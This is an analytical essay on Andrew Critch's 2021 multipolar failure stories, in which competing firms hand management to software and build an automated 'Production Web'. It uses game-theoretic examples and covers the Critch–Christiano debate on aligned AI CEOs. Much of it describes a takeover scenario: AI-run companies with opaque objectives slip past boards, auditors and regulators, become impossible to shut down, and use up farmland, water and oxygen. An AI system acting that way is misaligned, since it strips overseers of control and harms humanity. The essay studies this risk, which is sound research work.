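# How competition between firms sustains itself in Andrew Critch's 2021 multipolar failure stories

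## The 2021 stories and the ideas needed to follow them

A multipolar failure is a disaster that advanced artificial intelligence might lead to without any single machine, company or government causing it. A "multipolar" future has many powerful actors and none that dominates, unlike a "unipolar" future, which has one dominant actor. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a failure in a much-discussed set of short stories, which he posted on the web forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. In most of the stories, competing companies hand more and more of their work and decisions to software, because a company that holds back loses business to those that do not. Together they build an economy that no human steers and that gradually uses up what humans need to stay alive.

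Critch took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, traded stocks by algorithm in New York, and later joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already published the idea behind the stories. They imagined autonomous corporations that start out in fields such as finance and supply chain management, move into mining and forestry, and end up able to sustain and expand an economy without people. Humanity would then have nothing to trade with and so no hold over them. In a November 2020 post, Critch urged researchers to study many AI systems and many owners at once, but he didn't describe concretely how extinction might happen. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gave several such accounts in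 March. He wrote for people who think about existential risk from AI (the risk that it ends humanity), and above all for AI researchers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert contributed comments and ideas on the general concept of RAAPs. Critch set out problems and mostly left solutions aside, reasoning that bad things can happen even if nobody yet knows how to stop them.

### The Production Web

The main story, which Critch numbers 1a and subtitles "management first", begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers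 at various levels, including the chief executive in some companies. Companies that keep people in these jobs begin to fall behind, so they come under strong pressure to automate too.

The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, and they trade more and more with one another. Critch places them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company. Its robots can make almost anything if they have materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls the result a Production Web, a group of automated companies that supply one another and need no input from outside the group. The blogger Scott Alexander had described something similar in 2016 as an "ascended economy". One member of the web develops an engineering assistant, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots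 replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

At this stage people have little reason to complain, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which removes the paper trail auditors depend on. The courts are little help because antitrust policy is guided by consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Each company loosely maximises production in its sector, but its true objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for good business results in the early days of the software. This detail later became important to critics who read the story as one about misaligned AI.

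By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are everywhere, heavily defended, and involved in supplying basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have reason to keep humans content, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines don't, dwindle until no one can survive.

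### The variations

Story 1b, "engineering first", reaches the same ending through a different order of events. The first software writes code from engineers' plain-language instructions and displaces engineers. The tool that takes over management comes later, from a company already inside the Production Web.

In story 1c, the institutions that failed in 1a resist more. Some banks automate to keep pace with the transactions, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. The companies then move to countries with looser rules, which boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

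In Story 1d, the process takes little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin and gives away bargaining software. Developers use the software to set up decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that broker deals on their own and take a cut in GasCoin. Within five months, the DAOs are doing business with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, one DAO is building 100,000 free houses a day. In the second year, three DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

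The post also tells war stories, about countries whose systems for detecting attacks malfunction. Competition between firms plays no part in those.

Critch's argument rests more on the variation among his stories than on any one plot. He changes who automates first, what the banks do and how fast everything happens, but keeps the ending the same, to suggest that such details matter little as long as companies compete to produce. A sceptic can reply that the stories agree because one author wrote all the endings. This is partly right, because a story can show that a chain of events is coherent but not that it is likely. Critch in effect concedes this when he says that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the background market forces seem realistic to them, so those forces need examining.

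He also revised the plot of story 1a in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI written with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In this version, each company pursues a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status rather than production as such. The software learned these objectives by imitating human business leaders. Some companies keep their human workers out of idealism and soon can't match their competitors' prices. The ending is also more open. Humanity has to decide when and how to stop the web by physical means, and the best case is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

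The story has since appeared in a textbook, where *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells it starting from driverless tractors and warehouse robots that companies already use. Critch has also grown more worried. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he put the chance of extinction through a gradual takeover of industry at about 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. The 50% is a personal forecast, not based on a model. It also doesn't rest on competition alone, since by then Critch expected the process to succeed partly because between 1% and 10% of people would willingly tolerate it.

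### Boards, owners and aligned AI

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and are entitled to its profits. They elect a board, which oversees the company on their behalf and appoints a chief executive. Managers under the chief executive run the company from day to day. In the stories, software takes over management jobs at higher and higher levels, up to the chief executive's, but doesn't replace the board. An automated CEO is an AI system that makes a company's executive decisions on behalf of its board. At the end of story 1a, the boards still exist but no longer have any clear idea of what their companies are doing.

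In AI research, whether an automated CEO does what its board wants is a question of alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later became one of the stories' main critics, defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI can also overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

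A company is not a single person, and the members of its board may disagree. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as one stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one human. They leave open when a real institution meets that condition. This gap matters more than it may seem, because much of the later dispute depends on what a board "wants" when it dislikes the position that competition has put it in. If the condition is met, an AI can be aligned with its owner whether the owner is a person or a board. The 2021 debate uses the term "single-single alignment" for the alignment of one AI with one owner.

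The definition refers only to the owner. An automated CEO that tries hard to do what a steel company's board wants may poison a river if the board does not care about the river or believes it cannot afford to protect it.

### Costs that fall on others

Economists call a cost that one party causes and others bear an externality. Pollution is the usual example, since a factory keeps all the profit from its output but bears only a little of the harm from its smoke. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives an example much closer to the stories. It models a market of identical firms that can replace workers with AI, where the workers are also customers. A firm that automates a task keeps all the savings in wages, but the resulting drop in the displaced worker's spending is shared equally by all the firms.

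Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has ten firms, and that automating a task saves a firm 30 dollars but costs the industry 50 dollars in lost sales, split equally among the firms. A firm that automates one task loses 5 dollars in sales and comes out 25 dollars ahead, while each of the other nine loses 5 dollars. If all ten do the same, each saves 30 dollars but loses 50, leaving it 20 dollars poorer than if none had automated. Yet no firm gains by holding back on its own, because it would still lose 45 dollars from the other nine firms' layoffs and would save nothing.

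This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but all do worse if all make it than if none does. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model foresee the loss and automate anyway. A monopolist would hold back because it would bear the full 50 dollars itself, but the more competitors there are, the smaller the share of the damage each one bears. The dilemma is this stark only if every task is equally easy to automate. If tasks get steadily harder to automate, firms may automate only some of them, though often still more than would be best for their joint profits. All ten firms would gain from an agreement to hold back, and failing to reach or keep one is a bargaining failure.

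Countries can end up in the same position. In Story 1c, governments loosen their rules to attract automated companies. Grey and Segerie add international agreements to limit automation, which collapse because any country that breaks them captures the others' markets.

The layoff model differs from Critch's stories in two ways. Firms in the model suffer because their customers run out of money, whereas the Production Web eventually does without human customers, and humans lose control and finally their lives. Firms in the model also choose only once. This is enough to explain why companies go ahead with something that hurts them all, but not why one round of automation should make the next more urgent, and the stories depend on some such effect.

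### The general idea, and the question it raises

Critch calls what the stories have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process". He gives the everyday example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up, so it is also agent-agnostic. Sometimes the easiest way to keep one person from the restaurant is to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch does not treat such processes as agents with wishes of their own, and he does not think all of them are bad. His main example of such a process is competitive pressure to produce.

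Competitive pressure is the loss a firm suffers by not doing what its faster or cheaper rivals do. Every market has some of it, and people are usually glad of the low prices. But the stories require pressure that grows, or at least persists, because of how firms respond to it. The first question is whether competition between automated firms would sustain itself in this way. The second is whether it would stop if every automated CEO were obedient, really trying to do what its board wanted. Critch thinks obedience would not be enough, while Christiano and other critics think it would remove most of the danger.

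## Critch's case that competition between firms feeds itself

Critch's stories require that each firm that automates leaves the others with at least as much reason to follow as before, and that nobody who could stop the process does so. With other new technologies, the competitive pressure to adopt often fades. When a cheaper kiln becomes available, the brickworks that buy it undercut the ones that don't, but once they all have it, bricks cost less and no firm has an advantage.

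The stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* give two kinds of reasons why competition between firms continues. Some events create feedback by raising what the next firm gains from automating. Others only weaken the people and institutions that might slow the firms down. Critch doesn't separate the two, but weaker restraints matter only if something is pushing firms to automate.

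### Why one firm's automation moves the next

Story 1a begins with the sale of management software that recommends "more profitable business decisions". A company gains from the software immediately, even if no other company uses it, so a monopolist would buy it too. In their 2023 retelling, Critch and Russell add that the recommendations bring the company good publicity and its managers networking opportunities. The managers therefore gain personally while handing over their own work.

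Companies that keep people in charge then "begin to fall behind". By the end of the 2023 version, almost every company has either automated fully or closed. It makes little difference which happens to a particular company. Where managers refuse to change their minds, market selection gives the same result, as more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close.

The risk of falling behind explains why firms adopt the software, but not why the pressure to adopt it should grow as more of them do. The pressure might even shrink, because a company that has already lost half its customers saves less by cutting the cost of serving them. In the basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, the pressure stays the same: a firm gains the same amount by automating a task however many rivals have automated. The economists then let AI raise a firm's output as well as cut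 its costs, so each firm also hopes to take customers from the rest. All the firms expand together and nobody's share changes. The economists call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in one place. The pressure lasts but doesn't build up by itself, because by their formula the share a firm could hope to win gets smaller as the industry automates. Customers have less to spend, and each extra unit is a smaller part of a larger total.

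It does build up if the AI improves. In the same model, better AI leads firms to automate more, although the amount that would maximize their joint profits stays the same. In the stories, the process itself produces better AI. One company's engineering assistant upgrades the management software that other companies use. In Story 1d, the DAOs buy computing power from human companies to experiment with new bargaining methods, because better bargaining earns them more GasCoin. This is feedback, since automation pays for tools that make further automation more profitable.

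The feedback that matters most to Critch comes from trading partners. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they come to trade with one another. Automation is therefore like a telephone, whose value to each owner depends on how many other people have one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies exchange six messages to agree on a deal, three from each side. A human-run company takes a day to send each message and an automated one takes a minute. Two human-run companies need six days, so a company that handles one deal at a time closes five a month. If it automates and its partners don't, each deal takes about three days and it closes ten. If its partners automate too, each deal takes six minutes and it could close 7,200. Automating therefore doubles a company's deals if its partners are human-run, but multiplies them by about 700, from ten to 7,200, if its partners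 are already automated.

The same numbers show where the argument is weak. Measured in waiting time, automating saves the company three days per deal, whoever its partner is. The gain rises with the number of automated partners only if the company can use thousands of deals, and a steelworks that waits a week for ore can't. The effect should be strong in advertising, finance or freight booking and weaker wherever materials and machines set the pace. Critch puts the Production Web in materials, construction and utilities, so his story needs fast robots as well as fast negotiation.

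Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents reward speed when they buy things for people, perhaps more than they should. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents represent restaurants and contractors. The researchers told each shopping agent to find the business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price, but the agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, whereas its place in the search results made little difference to the leading models. The researchers concluded that a business in such a market may gain more by answering faster than by improving what it sells.

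This effect is stronger than Critch needs, since the agents favoured quick sellers even when speed didn't help the customer. It may also be temporary, because by the researchers' standard it was a mistake, which developers can try to train away. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what AI booking agents prefer, treats the habit as a fault that would prevent anyone from measuring a model's preferences. All the sellers in the simulation were software, so the experiment compared fast sellers with slow ones, not automated companies with human-run ones, though a person who takes an hour to reply would presumably come last every time.

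AI buyers might also favour other AI systems for reasons unrelated to speed. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), researchers had language models choose between two advertisements for a product, or two summaries of an academic paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly picked the AI-written text, and did so more often than human judges. But *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that eight models, when asked directly, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the researchers showed the models examples of how each had performed, the results didn't match those ratings. The evidence for such a bias is too inconsistent to rely on much, but Critch's argument doesn't depend on it, because a company can prefer automated partners simply to get more deals done.

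Banks matter in the stories because every deal ends in a payment. Once two companies can agree in minutes, a bank that takes a day to move the money causes nearly all of the remaining delay. In story 1a, companies stop using human-run banks and move to digital currencies, while in story 1c, some banks automate to keep up. Both changes encourage more automation, because faster payment makes automated trade even more profitable. The move to digital currencies in story 1a also removes a check on automated trade, because auditors lose the records they work from. That check lasts longer in story 1c, where the automated banks still have to report to governments.

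### Why nobody outside the firms steps in

The rest of the mechanism gives no firm a new reason to automate. It explains why people let the process go on.

Part of Critch's explanation is legal. He writes that the companies' cheap goods make it "difficult or impossible to present a case for liability or harm", because the legal system relies on the consumer welfare standard. This standard is part of antitrust law, which covers cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of monopoly. Courts applying it ask whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, mainly through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. The Production Web does well on that test because it sells people large quantities of goods at very low prices.

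American antitrust policy has shifted somewhat since 2021. Davis (2026), in *Antitrust 2026*, writes that low prices and high output were the main benchmarks for decades, but that enforcers now also consider workers, privacy, innovation and the wider effects of concentrated economic power. In the speech *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, Federal Trade Commission member Meador (2026) rejects the view that antitrust exists to maximise output. But Meador also says that a dominant position won through better products or lower prices "is not an antitrust concern", and that the law should act only where a firm gains or keeps dominance by colluding or by shutting others out. A company that prefers partners for their speed is not obviously doing either, so the speech supports Critch on this point.

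Still, Critch uses this one standard to explain too much of the law's failure. Antitrust law protects competition, which the stories already have plenty of. Breaking up every company in the Production Web would create more competitors under at least as much pressure. The harms to farmland, water and air at the end of the stories come under environmental and property law, where low prices are not a defence. The whole legal system would fail only if people also did not want to use it.

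Story 1d gives the fullest account of the political part of the explanation. One DAO builds free homes and automated farms. House prices fall, so many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or even new houses to keep them from pressing for regulation. Some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. Worried officials move more slowly than they would in a pandemic, because what worries them appears to be doing good. All this depends on people enjoying the benefits before the harm becomes plain.

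By then people can't easily do without the companies. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. They also cite the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. This is why the governments in story 1c see no peaceful way to shut the companies down.

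Dependence on the companies increases as they grow, which weakens this check over time. But dependence mainly makes it harder to shut the companies down, which is the most drastic thing a government could do. Governments closely regulate electricity companies even though nearly everyone depends on them.

### The analysis of 2023

Critch and Russell reduced their version of the story to four steps:

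1. AI spreads during a period when it benefits its users.
2. People gradually hand control to AI systems because institutions are under competitive pressure to work faster. They do so by automating internally, and by preferring to deal with other fully automated companies.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow the process down or stop it.
4. The companies come to form a closed loop, a set of industries whose outputs supply all their own inputs. Neither what they produce nor what they consume then gives them a reason to protect human well-being, and eventually they do harm.

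Of the two competitive pressures in this analysis, only the preference for automated partners makes the competition feed itself. A company benefits from automating internally whoever its partners are, so that pressure alone might produce a world full of very fast companies that still sold mainly to people. The preference for automated partners also explains why automated companies end up trading with one another and tend to form a closed loop.

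The four steps don't include banks or antitrust law. Those details from the 2021 stories are now examples of one general failure, that people don't agree to stop in time. This makes the argument less dependent on any particular institution, but it also leaves the third step unsupported, because the analysis doesn't explain why people would fail to agree. Harm enters only at the fourth step, when the web that competition built becomes dangerous because its members no longer need people. A critic can therefore accept everything about competitive pressure and still deny that the members would stop needing people.

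### Competition as a control loop

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch proposes that competitive pressure acts as the control loop in the Production Web stories. A control loop keeps a system near a target by correcting departures from it. For example, if someone opens a window, a thermostat runs the heating for longer until the room is warm again. Critch reasons that a process which survives disturbances probably has some kind of control loop behind it. In the stories, competitive pressure keeps the world "on track" towards faster and more powerful production, and eliminates slower methods, among which Critch counts human beings.

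The loop works through customers and suppliers. A company that slows down loses business until it speeds up again or closes, and if it closes, its rivals take over its business. Closing or reforming a single company therefore changes very little. Critch concludes that anyone who wants a different outcome should also look for ways to reduce the pressure on all companies at once.

The comparison with a thermostat is only partly accurate. A thermostat corrects deviations from a fixed setting, but in the stories there is no speed at which companies are fast enough. Competition makes slower companies catch up with the rest, as a thermostat would, but the growing number of automated partners also makes all the companies faster. An argument for the first effect does not establish the second. Critch's control loop would explain why automation is hard to reverse even in a market where the pressure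 had stopped growing.

Critch illustrates the loop with the differences between stories 1a, 1b and 1c. In all three, software ends up doing the work, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether companies abandon the banks or the banks automate themselves. If Critch is right about the competitive pressure, one can predict that machines will replace people without knowing whom they will replace first. A law that protected only managers, or a programme that modernised only the banks, would then change how automation spreads but not stop it.

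The changes don't alter the strength of the pressure. In every version, companies that don't automate fall behind. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments lose track of the companies, "only that they fall behind eventually", which is what a sceptic doubts. A harder test would be a story in which human approval costs a company 1% of its profit, or in which its largest customers insist on records that a person can audit. If the Production Web still formed, that would be some evidence that the process is robust.

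One reviewer, who ranked the post among the most important ever written on how AI might cause disaster, was unconvinced by Critch's assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. How heavily markets penalise slow firms is an empirical question, which changing the plot of the stories cannot settle.

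### Ten firms and one decision

A small example, which is not Critch's and uses illustrative numbers, shows why the strength of the pressure matters more than the order of events.

Ten identical firms each decide whether to drop human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve every major decision. Dropping it earns a firm 4 + 6x, where x is the share of the other nine firms that have already dropped it. The 4 comes from faster work inside the firm and the 6x from faster deals with automated partners. Dropping sign-off also costs the firm 3, for new software and errors a person would have caught. Each firm that drops it also lowers every firm's result by 0.8, including its own. If every firm keeps sign-off, each firm's result is zero.

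The first firm to move has no automated partners, so it nets 4 − 3 − 0.8 = 0.2. The last firm has nine, so moving improves its result by 4 + 6 − 3 − 0.8 = 6.2. But when all ten have moved, each earns 10, pays 3 and suffers ten harms of 0.8, ending at −1. The table gives a firm's result in several situations and adds a second case with a starting gain of 1 instead of 4.

| Other firms that have dropped sign-off | This firm keeps it | This firm drops it, starting gain 4 | This firm drops it, starting gain 1 |
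|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| 4 | −3.2 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| 5 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 9 | −7.2 | −1.0 | −4.0 |

With a starting gain of 4, a firm does better by dropping sign-off, whatever the others have done. Competitive pressure is the gap between dropping it and keeping it, and this gap widens from 0.2 to 6.2 even as everyone's result gets worse. Once three firms have dropped it, even those three are slightly worse off than if no firm had. It makes no difference which firm goes first. If one firm keeps sign-off on principle, the other nine still drop it, and the firm that kept it ends up at −7.2. This closely matches the process Critch describes, which doesn't depend on which firm does what.

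With a starting gain of 1, and the same harm and advantage of automated partners as before, a firm that drops human sign-off alone loses 2.8, so ten firms that begin with sign-off can now keep it indefinitely. Even when four others have dropped it, a fifth firm would lose a little by joining them. But once five of the other nine have dropped it, a firm gains by doing the same, and the rest follow until all ten are at −4.

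### Dilemmas and tipping points need different remedies

The case with a starting gain of 4 is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The economist Thomas Schelling extended such dilemmas beyond two players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He started from ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He asked how large a group has to be before its members gain by holding back together while everyone else carries on. With the ten firms here, the answer is nine. If nine firms keep sign-off and one drops it, the nine are at −0.8 each, slightly better than −1. If only eight keep it, they are at −1.6 each and would have done better to join the race. Even a group of nine is unstable, because any member that drops out goes from −0.8 to just above zero.

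Talking doesn't solve this kind of dilemma, because each of the ten firms will still gain by dropping sign-off even if they all agree that they would be better off with it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas draw the same conclusion about layoffs and recommend taxing each automated task by the amount that automating it costs other firms. In the earlier layoff example, where automating a task saved a firm 30 dollars and cost ten firms 50 dollars between them, the tax would be 45 dollars. The firm's gain of 25 dollars would become a loss of 20, so it would keep the worker.

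Firms that deal with one another for years may be able to enforce restraint by punishing any firm that abandons it. This requires patient firms that can see what the others are doing, as Dasdan (2025) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why firms use higher productivity to increase output rather than shorten hours. A firm can see its rivals' prices, but it can't easily see whether a person or a program approves their decisions.

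The case with a starting gain of 1 has a tipping point, and talking may be enough to keep or restore sign-off. Each firm is content to keep sign-off as long as it trusts most of the others to do so. The danger is an outside push, such as a supplier giving its software away or a government subsidising the first users, and regulators may only have to prevent that. Recovery is also easier. If six of the ten firms restore sign-off together, each goes from −4 to −3.2 and none wants to leave the group. The other four then gain by restoring it too, and all ten return to zero without a tax or a penalty.

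The ten-firm example also shows that when the pressure feeds itself, a small fine can work at the start but a much larger one is needed later. Suppose that the starting gain is 4, that nobody has moved yet, and that a regulator imposes a fine of 0.3 on any firm that drops sign-off. A firm no longer gains by moving first, so the fine has turned the dilemma into a tipping point. But if one firm moves anyway, the next gains about 0.9 by following, which is more than the fine. Once nine have moved, only a fine above 6.2 would stop the tenth. This is one of the situations Schelling described, in which the penalty needed to keep people in a group gets smaller as more of them join.

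The stories mostly describe a dilemma in which companies face growing pressure to adopt a technology. Management software is profitable even for the first company that buys it, so companies would not all keep going without it if left alone. Some episodes are closer to tipping points. Nobody gains by being the only one to accept a new currency, and in Story 1d CoinMart gives away its bargaining software to get people trading in GasCoin. A regulator might have done a lot of good in the first month of that story, whereas in Story 1a it would have had to restrain companies that each had something to gain from the first day.

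The stories do not quite open with a dilemma, because nobody is suffering yet. If the harm in the ten-firm example is zero, the first firm to drop sign-off gains 1, all ten end up at 7, and none of them would sign an agreement to hold back. The dilemma appears only if the harm later rises to 0.8. All the firms then end up at −1, and any firm that restores sign-off alone falls to −7.2. If the harm settles at 0.6 instead, the race is just as hard to leave, but every firm finishes at +1, better off than before the race began. Strong competitive pressure therefore does not prove that the outcome will be bad.

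The example also assumes that the firms bear the harm. If it falls only on people outside them, the firms stay at 7 and have no reason to bargain with one another, so any restraint has to come from governments. Critch's boards are between these two cases. Their members need food and oxygen like everyone else, but they start to feel the loss only when most of their rivals and suppliers have automated. That is also when a company that slows down on its own has the most to lose.

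## Why obedient AI in every firm would not be enough, on Critch's account

No board gives an order in the 2021 stories. In the post's comments, Christiano asked why an automated CEO that was aligned with its board wouldn't just explain to the board where things were heading. Critch replied in several comments, describing how obedient AI could take part in the disaster.

### The check-ins

At first, the automated CEO and its board hold regular check-ins, where the AI reports and the board corrects it, which keeps the AI's decisions closer to what the board wants. But the board realizes that the check-ins are slowing the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, because "done is better than perfect". Other boards are doing the same, and each wishes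 the rest would stop, but neither the boards nor their AIs manage to arrange this. By the time the boards and their AIs have something urgent to discuss, they hardly meet.

Here the AI gives the board an honest warning and then follows an instruction. It is aligned at both points by Christiano's own 2018 definition, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The board chooses to give up control and knows roughly what it is losing. What the AI does afterwards, when nobody is checking, is more disputed. Christiano thinks an AI CEO that drifts away from its board's wishes is simply misaligned.

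An AI CEO that checks in with its board less often is more likely to misunderstand what the board wants, because it has less to go on. Critch and Russell describe a way of designing AI, called an assistance game, in which a system starts out unsure what a person wants and learns from what the person does. Such a system would learn little from a board it rarely met. A faster CEO also makes more of the trade-offs that its board wishes it didn't have to make. Suppose a board would like to keep the wetland beside its factory but cares more about staying in business. An AI that drains the wetland to keep up with a rival is following the board's priorities correctly. Better AI could reduce the misunderstandings, perhaps to almost none, but it wouldn't remove the regretted trade-offs, because they come from the market.

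An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible board can end up with very few check-ins. The AI's errors cost the company money until the next check-in finds them, so their yearly cost is 100 million dollars divided by the number of check-ins that year. Each check-in is also a pause in which the company loses some business to its rivals, and a pause of the same length loses more as its trading partners automate and deals get faster.

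| Business lost per check-in | Best number of check-ins a year | Yearly loss from errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million dollars | 10 | 10 million dollars |
| 4 million dollars | 5 | 20 million dollars |
| 25 million dollars | 2 | 50 million dollars |

When each check-in costs 25 million dollars, a board that still holds ten a year loses 260 million, including losses from errors, while a board that holds two loses 100 million. A director would find it hard to defend holding ten. But the business a company loses during its own check-ins goes to its rivals, and it wins business from them during theirs. If the companies are all alike, these gains and losses cancel out, but each company's annual losses from errors have still risen from 10 million dollars to 50 million. All of them would gain by going back to ten check-ins together.

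The board in this example never gives up check-ins entirely, because the fewer it holds, the longer the errors run and the more the next check-in is worth. If errors became more expensive, the board would bring some back. The example would reach the stories' ending only if the cost of delay kept rising or much of the harm fell on people outside the company.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who also commented on the post, took Critch to be assuming that keeping an AI aligned always makes it less capable, so each company must either give up some alignment or go out of business. Check-ins probably do make an AI less capable by slowing it down, however good it is, because the people on the board don't get any faster.

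How much a company loses by checking in depends on what the check-in involves. Another reader suspected that Critch and Christiano were imagining different things. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. An AI that takes a good part of its original training effort to correct looks much more like the badly misaligned system Christiano describes. Critch's account works best if check-ins are easy but still too slow. But a company may not have to stop while its board talks. One copy of the software could meet the board while others kept trading, so only the decisions that needed approval would have to wait.

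### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch told Christiano that they were using "aligned" differently. He took Christiano to mean a property that an AI either has or lacks, whereas Critch means a quantity that can rise or fall, or the work of raising it. He expects researchers to find ways to increase alignment, but not ways to guarantee that it is perfect. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but thought the CEO in Critch's account was very poorly aligned.

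Critch used arithmetic to show why it is unsafe to treat a number just below 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 1 by itself any number of times still gives 1, but multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. If 0.9999 is the chance that the board would approve of any one decision, this is the chance that it would approve of a million in a row. The chance that it would approve of every decision drops below one half after about 6,900 decisions.

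But a company doesn't need a perfect record. The same figures imply about a hundred bad decisions in a million, which would be an excellent result for a human executive. The tiny number is the company's chance of survival only if every bad decision is ruinous. If one bad decision in a thousand is ruinous, the company has about a 90% chance of getting through all million decisions without ruin.

The arithmetic also doesn't account for correcting bad decisions. If every bad decision would be ruinous if left uncorrected, but check-ins catch 99.9% of them in time, the chance of avoiding ruin is again about 90%.

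Finally, the multiplication assumes that each decision can go wrong independently of the others, which is often untrue of software. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that spoils all its decisions, and that it otherwise makes no mistakes. Its chance of a perfect record is then 99.99%, however many decisions it makes. But if the flaw is there, everything goes wrong at once. In the stories, companies in nearly every industry run variants of the same software, so they might all have the same flaw.

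Critch used the arithmetic to make a point about rounding, not to forecast how long a company would last. It matters to the rest of his account mainly because it leaves out the ways people stop small errors from becoming large ones. Check-ins are one of those ways, and the boards give them up. Competition may also push the errors in one direction. Random errors partly offset one another, but an AI whose board has told it to hurry will probably err towards speed repeatedly.

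Critch considered the reply that there might be a "basin of convergence" around perfect alignment. An AI that started close enough to perfect would then help people find and fix its remaining faults. If this is right, multiplying 0.9999 by itself is the wrong model, because the error rate would fall over time. Critch doubted that the basin is wide, or that anyone could define it without considering the other parties and how they bargain.

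### Why the companies' deals leave people out

Christiano also asked how aligned machines could keep building factories and supplying electricity while food and oxygen ran out. Critch replied that alignment would have gradually slipped by then. The companies' bargains succeed on simple objectives, such as maximising production. They fail on complex objectives, such as safeguarding human values, and on any that conflict with production, which he says include making sure that humans exist. Each board accepts the slippage in its own company but wishes the other boards would not accept it in theirs.

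Output is easier to bargain over than effects on people. A steelmaker and a builder can agree on 10,000 tonnes at a set price by Friday, and both can see whether the steel arrives on time. If they also wanted the deal to leave the nearby town no worse off, they would have to decide what counts as worse and which of them was to blame for any damage. Negotiators who close deals in minutes would be tempted to leave the town out of the deal. After thousands of such deals, the companies could be very good at producing things together but have hardly any agreements about people, even though nobody wanted this.

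This explains the middle of the stories better than the end. Human values are hard to write into a contract, but protection for oxygen or water isn't, because people can measure the oxygen in the air or the water in a reservoir at least as easily as the quality of a steel beam. If companies can't agree to protect these, it can only be because protecting them gets in the way of production, rather than because the aim is too complex, which makes the problem an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

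### Good enough to deploy

Critch thinks reliability largely determines how soon companies adopt an AI system, but that they want only enough of it, which he expects by default to mean enough to maintain or increase the owner's competitive advantage. A system could meet that standard and still be far from safe in a world economy full of similar systems. In the Production Web, each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running, but the web as a whole is not aligned with humanity.

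This was partly a reply to a charge of inconsistency. Christiano recalled Critch writing earlier that reliability dominated deployment decisions so much that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. Yet in the stories, people choose less reliable systems because those systems can do more. The two views are compatible if companies reject systems below a threshold of reliability and choose among the rest by speed. The two men left open the empirical question of where companies will set that threshold. Critch noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies plan.

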